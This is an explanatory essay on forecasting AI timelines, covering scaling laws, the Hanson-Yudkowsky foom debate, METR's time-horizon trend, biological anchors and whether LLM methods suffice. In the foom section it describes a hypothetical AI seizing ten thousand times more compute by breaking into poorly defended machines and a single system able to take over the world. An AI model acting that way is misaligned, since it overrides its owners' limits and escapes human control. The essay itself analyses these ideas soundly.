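# AI timelines from scaling trends and the predictability of architectural breakthroughs

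## What are the two ways of forecasting in dispute?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The most important level here is outperforming people at most tasks. Informed guesses about when AI will reach it differ by decades, in large part because forecasters disagree about what counts as evidence. Some measure how fast AI's abilities and the computing power behind them have grown, and extrapolate those trends. Others expect a new kind of learning algorithm to make those trends irrelevant, perhaps within days of its discovery.

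### Training, compute, architecture and paradigm

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters. Training sets these values. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. In training, it received a stretch of text and assigned a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusted the parameters slightly so that the correct token would get a higher probability next time. OpenAI repeated this over about 300 billion tokens.

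Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, and researchers count it in individual operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, that gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need ten years to do this, so companies train such models on many chips at once.

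A network's architecture is how its parts connect and what each one computes. Before 2017, researchers usually processed language with recurrent networks, which take in text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, in which each position in a text can draw directly on the others instead of relying on a summary. Nearly all of today's large language models (LLMs) are transformers.

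A paradigm is broader than an architecture, because it also includes the training method and data. LLMs form one paradigm, in which developers train a network to predict text, then train it further for dialogue, reasoning and tool use. Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s, belongs to a different paradigm, because its staff wrote facts and rules into it by hand. Replacing the transformer in an LLM with another kind of network would change the architecture but not the paradigm.

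### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, data and parameters with broadly the same methods. As language models grew, researchers noticed that prediction error fell along a smooth curve, and they fitted formulas to it. These formulas are scaling laws. A simple version relates error to compute alone:

L = E + A/C^a

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text that was not in its training data. C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants A and a from completed training runs. A sets the size of the avoidable error, and the exponent a sets how quickly that error shrinks as compute grows.

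If the exponent a is 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about a hundred times the compute. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to keep multiplying. A better architecture can lower A in the same formula. Cutting A by a tenth reduces the avoidable error as much as doubling the compute, which researchers would call a compute-equivalent gain of two.

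The formula does not predict whether a model can do bookkeeping or prove a theorem. It also describes only the methods that produced its data, so a new paradigm might follow a different curve.

### Foom

The idea of a sudden jump is much older than LLMs. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The argument does not establish how fast this would happen, since each generation of machines might take an afternoon or ten years. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by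 the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

Speed became the main issue in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom", which imitates the sound of a sudden expansion, means that one system or a small group goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in anywhere from days to about two years, and the rest of the world does not keep up. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at essentially all intellectual work.

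Hanson summarised the case for rapid AI self-improvement before arguing against it. A machine can rewrite its own code, whereas people change themselves mostly by thinking new thoughts. As an AI improves itself, it gets better at making further improvements, so its growth speeds up. With a big enough advantage in growth rate, a single computer might go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

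In Yudkowsky's own version of the argument, past improvements came from processes that hardly changed themselves. Natural selection produced ever more elaborate animals, and human brains produced ever more science, while selection and the brain stayed nearly the same. An AI redesigning itself would have no such fixed part. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives two equations for the difference. With a constant source of effort, progress y after time t is y = mt, a straight line. If the rate of progress depends on the progress already made, then dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt), the curve of compound interest. Yudkowsky expected a real system either to stall, as each improvement failed to yield another, or to accelerate rapidly, because a pace that humans could comfortably follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

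One commenter on the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. That seems correct, since the same equation describes a savings account growing at 3% a year. Yudkowsky also said he had no mathematics that could predict the trajectory. He based his case for speed on hardware. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he estimated that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ consecutive operations in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered that whole range a narrow window. He added that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week.

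Hanson's doubts were mainly about the small group. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another in secret until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, whose team tried in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought the example missed the point because Engelbart's inventions did little to improve the minds doing the inventing.

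Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011. Hanson's later account of his position, Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*, states their main disagreement most clearly. They differ over how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If a few large ones remain, a team might find one, build an AI around it, and have that AI find the others before any competitor catches up. If intelligence is mostly an accumulation of small pieces, no single discovery would give a team that kind of lead. Yudkowsky had already written that intelligence is "mostly about architecture". Hanson credited AI's successes mostly to cheaper hardware and many small contributions.

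Hanson still held this opinion in his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces the passage, which lists fifteen reasons for doubt. One is that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites are weaker than his assertions. The list is better read as a well-informed economist's judgement than as proof.

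### Progress that follows compute

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, suspected instead that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would not solve it.

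Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, shifted opinion towards hardware. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but broadly similar in design. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the essayist Gwern Branwen recalled that many researchers first dismissed it as a colossal waste and within a few years were calling its results obvious. Branwen had once been keenly interested in automated architecture search, in which programs look for better network designs, but he later judged that the compute would have been better used to enlarge a standard model.

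That is one enthusiast's reading, and some of his forecasts failed. He expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and the release of ChatGPT proved him wrong within months. He also wondered whether very simple networks might match transformers once they were large enough. In later notes on the essay, he concedes that they have remained distinctly inferior, so architecture still matters.

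Neither side in the 2008 debate correctly predicted how AI would develop. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of scanned human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised sooner than his position in the debate implied.

### When, how abruptly and by what method

Arguments about AI's future often conflate three questions. The timeline question is when powerful AI will arrive. The takeoff question is how fast AI will go from roughly human-level to far superhuman. The paradigm question is which method will produce it. Takeoff speed is measurable in principle. For example, in a later debate with Yudkowsky, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double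 over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year.

A forecaster can coherently expect either a sudden or a gradual takeoff from either the current paradigm or a new one, though people tend to assume that a new paradigm implies a sudden takeoff and that the current paradigm implies a gradual one.

| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Current paradigm** | LLMs improve year by year as companies spend more on training | An AI that is slowly improving itself obtains far more compute, and its progress runs away |
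| **New paradigm** | A new algorithm works but needs so much hardware that it takes a decade to pass human level by a wide margin | A small project finds a new algorithm and has superintelligence within months |

LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, describes the gradual route through a new paradigm. A self-improving system might need years or decades because its learning algorithm requires more than the available hardware can supply, or because it has to wait for feedback from the real world, as when a crop experiment takes a full growing season regardless of the experimenter's ability.

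Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* gives the best illustration of a sudden jump without a new paradigm. It describes an AI that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned, but then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by renting it or breaking into poorly defended machines. Even if that makes the AI only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, which can go from inert to a chain reaction when someone adds more of the same metal. The thought experiment is not evidence that any real AI is that close to such a threshold.

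The bottom right-hand cell is closest to the 2008 foom scenario. The researcher Steven Byrnes has more recently defended a version in which the new algorithm resembles the brain's. The scenario has no date attached, and the Singularity Institute said it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur.

### The case for trusting trends

This absence of dates is the starting point for a simple argument. Nobody can date a breakthrough in advance, anybody can measure a trend, and so timelines should rest on trends. The conclusion needs more support than that sentence supplies. At least six premises stand behind it:

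1. The arrival of a new paradigm really is unforeseeable. Branwen offers a case in point: diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, took over image generation after 2020, and he had seen nobody explain even in hindsight why researchers should have expected it.
2. Compute and capability have grown regularly enough for extrapolation to beat guesswork.
3. The trend measures the right thing. A lower loss or a higher test score has to translate into doing most human tasks well and, for forecasts about the economy, into changes in how people work.
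4. Money, chips, electricity and data can keep growing for as long as the forecast requires.
5. AI that does AI research will not bend the curve sharply, as Good and Yudkowsky thought it would.
6. Breakthroughs big enough to leave the trend behind are rare. A measured trend already includes the ordinary inventions made while it was running, so extending it assumes only that inventions of that size keep coming.

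Breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that doesn't show that large ones are rare. Suppose a discovery that overturned the trend had a 3% chance of happening in any given year. No one could predict the year, but the chance of at least one such discovery within a decade would be about 26%. A timeline based only on trends would leave out this possibility.

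## How is a date read off a capability trend, and how well has this worked?

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs a measure of ability that has grown steadily and a level on that measure that counts as arrival. Recent forecasts of this kind mostly use the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025.

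### From timed tasks to a date

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average and are paid to attempt a task as quickly as they can. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the task's length would be two hours.

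An AI model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it take actions on a computer. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task and p is the AI's chance of completing it, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α. The constant β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

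Suppose an AI's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, and it has even odds on four-hour tasks. Its odds are two to one on two-hour tasks (a 67% chance), four to one on one-hour tasks (80%), and one to two on eight-hour tasks (33%). Its 50% time horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour. The AI may need only a few minutes for any of these tasks, because the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works.

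The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the last step, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling is the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

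METR's original data, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old set (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

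The 196-day figure in the last column uses the old estimates for the three earliest models, which METR did not retest. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, about 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 with results from newer models, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and a horizon of about one working week for the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

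To get a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target, then multiplies by the doubling time. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one of 2,000 hours, about a year of work for one person, takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months each. Reaching 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings from the horizon of about 12 hours that METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

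| Doubling time | 2,000 hours, counting from 12 hours in February 2026 | 2,000 hours, counting from 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | mid-2030 | early 2030 |
| 4 months | mid-2028 | autumn 2028 |
| 3.6 months | spring 2028 | summer 2028 |

The forecaster chooses the 2,000-hour target, and a different choice can move the date by more than a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubts that a year-long software project is a single task. An hour spent debugging one failing test is hard to share out because each action depends on the one before, but a month of work usually splits into parts that several people can do at once. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, then AIs that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could divide up a project of any size among themselves. If the latest rate continues, the 50% horizon will reach 80 hours in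 early 2027. Cotra thinks dividing up the work this way probably won't fully succeed, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

METR's horizons could all be wrong by the same factor. Its contractors start each task with little background, and an engineer who already knew the code would often be faster. If the true horizons are a tenth of the published ones, reaching the target takes 3.3 more doublings. That adds 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, or 12 months if it is 3.6 months, however distant the target is.

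The further a trend is extended, the more an error in its slope shifts the predicted date. If the doubling time is seven months but is mistaken for 3.6, the predicted date for 2,000-hour tasks will be 19 months too early. For tasks of ten working years, which are nine doublings away, it will be 30 months too early.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested both kinds of error. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts and leaves out people who failed. The analysis carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

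A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by four to eight months. In March, METR (2026) corrected a smaller error in its curve fitting that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. That error shifts the date by one or two months.

Errors that affect old and new models differently are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend line. For example, when METR changed its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, though the two analyses covered mostly the same AIs. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

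ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias, which cannot be checked with the public data. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, recent models have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true trend is steeper.

METR also has the least data at the top of the scale. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed timed runs on only five of them, so METR estimated the times for the other 26. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which left few tasks hard enough to show its limit. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates,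 so the figure of a working week is less certain than the early points on the chart.

### Whether the line is straight

METR fitted several curves to its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential did much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The lack of slowing is a reason to leave a ceiling out of the fit, but it is weak evidence that no ceiling exists, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential.

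Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to data from the larger set of tasks. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so a forecaster who picks one is relying on a belief about how AI progress works.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had recently sped up on three measures of ability. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up. If the acceleration came from a training method that suits checkable tasks, the faster slope applies only to those tasks and overstates progress on others.

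METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to the relation between difficulty and human time.

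The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly harder for AIs than two-minute ones. An AI that moves from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold. The new curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian used.

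Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted their direct estimates of AI ability, after rescaling, the points almost exactly matched METR's chart. METR's line seems to track ability well, but it is a mistake to read every point on it as a number of human minutes.

The finding matters more for dates, because the target is a number of human hours. The longest METR tasks in the reanalysis were about 30 hours, and nobody has measured how much harder a 2,000-hour task is for an AI than a 200-hour one. At the same rate of improvement, AIs could cross that range in a few months if the curve has another flat stretch there, but would take years if it is steep.

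### Hours on a benchmark and hours at work

Forecasters usually want to know about real jobs, and METR has never claimed that its tasks represent them. METR states on its methods page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, which mostly involve other people and goals that no program can score. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, starting from very different levels.

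OpenAI and Google have now published internal figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours on this work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons on real work with those extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models. The real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. These extrapolations are shaky, because Naam converted scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons, and METR (2026) had already cautioned that its 80% figures are not independent estimates, since it fits one two-parameter curve to easy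 and hard tasks together. Some tasks that employees give an AI may also be impossible for anyone. These problems still can't easily explain a gap of more than thirty times, and METR's own November update found AIs falling short on work that needs judgement.

If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter but double just as fast, real work stays about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the latest rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and METR's growth rate is the wrong one for forecasting jobs. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence against seven years of model releases, but it is the only direct evidence so far about how fast the real-work horizon grows.

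### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasts based on the time horizon have been both too high and too low. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought the horizon to eight hours by that August. The actual figure that month was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Much larger training runs had produced no big jump.

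Cotra instead underestimated progress. In mid-January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from the long-run doubling time gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra was forecasting more than 100 hours by December.

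The forecast error came almost entirely from the assumed growth rate. Starting from five hours, 13 months of growth gives a horizon of about 18 hours if it doubles every seven months, and about 61 if it doubles every 3.6. The 40-hour horizon reported in November is close to Cotra's 80th percentile from January and well below the revised forecast. Even doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would not grow from 40 hours to 100 before the end of the year. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but Cotra may have overcorrected after one surprising model.

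*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, offers a more detailed test. In the scenario, horizons double faster and faster, and by March 2027 an AI can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, more quickly and cheaply. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since graded its measurable predictions and found progress running at about 65% of the forecast pace. In a later check, the figure was about 75%.

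The scenario predicted a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after it came out. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take until about November 2027. This is a good result for a forecast that most readers thought wildly aggressive, but it covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI begins to speed up AI research. The most dramatic events all depend on the later part. The scenario also does much worse in Naam's comparison with real work, which puts its horizons at more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google.

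These cases are few and concern one technology over two years. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested extrapolation much more broadly in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using historical costs for 66 technologies. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the few years before it, forecast the years after it, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant average amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is:

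σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of years of past data used. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope. This error adds to the forecast error every year, so the second term grows with the square of τ.

With six years of data and a two-year forecast, the term for future shocks is 2 and the term for uncertainty about the slope is 0.7, so future shocks matter more. For a ten-year forecast, the terms are 10 and 16.7. Uncertainty about the slope is the larger term whenever the forecast covers more years than the data. Someone who trusts only METR's trend since 2024 has less than three years of data, so slope uncertainty is larger in any forecast of three years or more.

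Farmer and Lafond found that real forecast errors across very different technologies matched the spread their model predicted, after they allowed for shocks that persist from one year to the next. This is good evidence that simple extrapolation works, as long as the forecaster also reports how fast the uncertainty grows. The finding carries over imperfectly to AI because their data track the cost of making a known product in dollars, which mean the same thing at both ends of the chart. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that an hour of human work doesn't keep the same meaning along an AI trend.

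### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast before anyone had timed AIs against engineers was *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which Cotra circulated in 2020 while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom had compared computers with the brain's processing power in 1998. Cotra instead asked how much compute it would take to train a system that could do what a brain does.

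Biological estimates of the compute needed vary widely. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴. The nervous systems of all our ancestors, over the whole of evolution, might have performed 10⁴¹. Between these extremes, Cotra placed estimates for neural networks of roughly the brain's size, trained on tasks that give feedback after seconds, hours or years. Cotra weighted all these estimates by plausibility to get a probability distribution for the compute needed with 2020 methods, then projected how fast that need would fall as algorithms improved, how fast compute would get cheaper, and how much more developers would spend. The resulting median date was around 2050.

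A simplified calculation combines these parts. If the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of the range, it is about 38 doublings above the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3. Cotra assumed roughly that algorithmic progress halves the compute required every two and a half years, that the price of compute halves at the same rate, and that spending doubles every two years. Together these trends close 1.3 doublings a year, so closing the whole gap takes 29 years from 2020.

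Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used brain comparisons in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. His deeper objection is that a brain and an AI program work differently, so the resources one needs are almost no guide to what the other needs. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

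Yudkowsky argued that the compute needed to build AI depends on how much its builders understand, and could range from very little to more than is feasible. He expected the decisive methods to be ones nobody had yet found, so he thought a compute figure based on the methods of 2020 could not predict when they would arrive. He declined to give his own distribution over dates, but admitted that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050.

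The objection concerns the method's weakest point. With METR's chart, a tenfold error in level shifts the date by a year or two. Cotra's anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or 56 doublings, which would take more than 40 years at the assumed rates. Weighting the anchors produces a median that depends as much on the weights as on any fact about brains.

It doesn't follow that an unknown paradigm caused the forecast to miss. In 2022 Cotra moved the median earlier, to about 2040, partly because language models had improved faster than expected. Much of the later evidence concerns the rates in the forecast. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months, rather than every two or three years. With that single change, the simplified calculation closes the gap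 by 2.4 doublings a year instead of 1.3, and the date moves from about 2049 to about 2036. The error was again in the slope of a trend, and it was found while developers were still scaling up much the same kind of network. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. He expected the methods themselves to change, but so far faster progress within the old ones has had more to do with it.

### Starting from the difficulty of the task

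Ege Erdil, who worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI, argues that forecasters rely too much on what AI has already learned to do. AI has mastered the tasks that were easiest for it, so its past successes are a biased sample of everything people do. He would instead judge the difficulty of each remaining task in its own right.

His 2025 essay on this takes its evidence from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are easy for people are hard for machines. Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people do both so well that they hardly notice the effort. There has been very little time for an ability to do chess or algebra to evolve. People are bad at these by any absolute standard, and computers surpassed human ability with modest resources. Human effort is therefore a misleading guide to how difficult a task will be for a machine. The length of time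 over which evolution shaped an ability may be a better one. On this reasoning, rapid progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about when a robot will be able to do a plumber's job.

The reanalyses of METR's data partly support Erdil. The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but hardly at all among those that take between two and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work that found only a weak relation between human time and difficulty for video understanding and for a broad range of economically useful tasks, so a horizon measured in human hours does not transfer easily to that kind of work.

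Erdil's alternative relies on evolutionary history, which is another biological anchor. Difficulty depends on the method as well as the task, a problem Yudkowsky would recognise. Writing fluent prose looked extremely hard for machines until researchers trained large networks to predict text, when it became one of the first things they did well. An estimate of difficulty is also harder to check than a trend, which METR can test against the next model within months. Erdil's approach is most useful for work that AI still almost always fails at, because forecasters have no trend to extend for it.

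## Will scaling current methods bring superhuman performance on most tasks?

Scaling trends can predict when AI will be superhuman at most tasks only if current methods can reach that level. Several of the people who did most to create modern AI think these methods can't, and some have left large companies to develop different ones.

### What the claim covers

"Most tasks" could mean most hours of paid work, or only most of the work that people do at a computer. The difference is large, because nursing, cooking and plumbing fill so many hours. "Superhuman" could mean better than an average adult, a typical professional or the best expert in a field. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) used a demanding version of the claim, in which language models do most or all economically useful cognitive work better than human experts. Carlini, a computer security researcher who was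 about to join Anthropic, would not have been surprised to see this within three to five years, but five years of ordinary improvement would not have surprised him either.

Besides making networks larger, developers now train them with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. A model attempts a problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the choices in the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 this way, starting from a language model it already had. The method needs some early successes, because if every attempt fails, the marks don't show which choices were better. Developers also let models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and give them tools such as web search and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

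A checker remains useful after training. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and the checker can then identify the correct answer. Without a checker, someone has to find the few correct answers among about 95 wrong ones.

"Current methods" can reasonably be taken to mean the LLM paradigm, since the claim would be empty if every invention counted as a current method once it worked. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, recently joined OpenAI to study new architectures. If he succeeds, the result could still be an LLM and so count as a current method, unlike a system that learned entirely from its own experience, without human text.

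### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The best-known historical argument for scaling comes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back, until someone overtakes them with a general method and far more computation. In chess, the winning method was a massive search through possible moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode what grandmasters know. In Go, it was search combined with learning from self-play. A medical program from the 1970s also relied on experts' knowledge. Its developers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then rules, so the program lacked everything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words.

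Branwen's stronger claim, the 2020 scaling hypothesis, is that once researchers have an architecture that keeps working as it grows, they can get increasingly intelligent behaviour by training larger networks on more data. They would not have to program reasoning or planning, which a large enough network would learn as a way of reducing its prediction error.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen gives the example of text style transfer, or rewriting a passage in another style, which was its own research field until general language models made its specialised methods pointless. He also found old papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but too little compute to make it work. In 2022, he correctly guessed that mathematics might be the next surprise, with automated theorem proving about to improve suddenly after a slow and expensive start. He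 also expected the largest vision models to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, but later conceded that nobody had shown this.

Past successes in chess, Go, speech recognition and image labelling can't show that general methods also win where nobody knows how to define a score, because all four have scores that a computer can calculate. The bitter lesson also favours any general method that makes good use of compute, and LLMs are only one of these. Sutton himself doubts LLMs. He said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they depend on human knowledge and that systems learning from experience might eventually overtake them, which would be another instance of his lesson.

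### Predicted ceilings and the results of 2026

People who expect LLMs to hit a ceiling sometimes compare them to a tower meant to reach the moon, which gets closer with every floor but will never arrive. Carlini replies that physics explains why the tower fails, but nobody has found a comparable law for LLMs. Critics have instead named things that LLMs would never do. Carlini did this himself around 2021, when he thought that predicting the next token couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He now advises anyone who believes in a limit to name it in advance and admit they were wrong if a model passes it.

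His own March 2025 list of possible barriers included learning from very few examples and doing better than the training data. Models had already made progress on both. For example, language models trained on the chess games of weak players had learned to play better than those players. He thought producing new knowledge was the barrier most likely to hold, though he found it hard to define.

Progress on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, shows that a low benchmark score may not reflect a lasting limit on what LLMs can reason about. Problems in Tier 4, its hardest level, are close to research mathematics but have definite answers that a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated,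 as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* But people wrote the problems and already knew the answers, so the test can't show whether a model can discover anything new.

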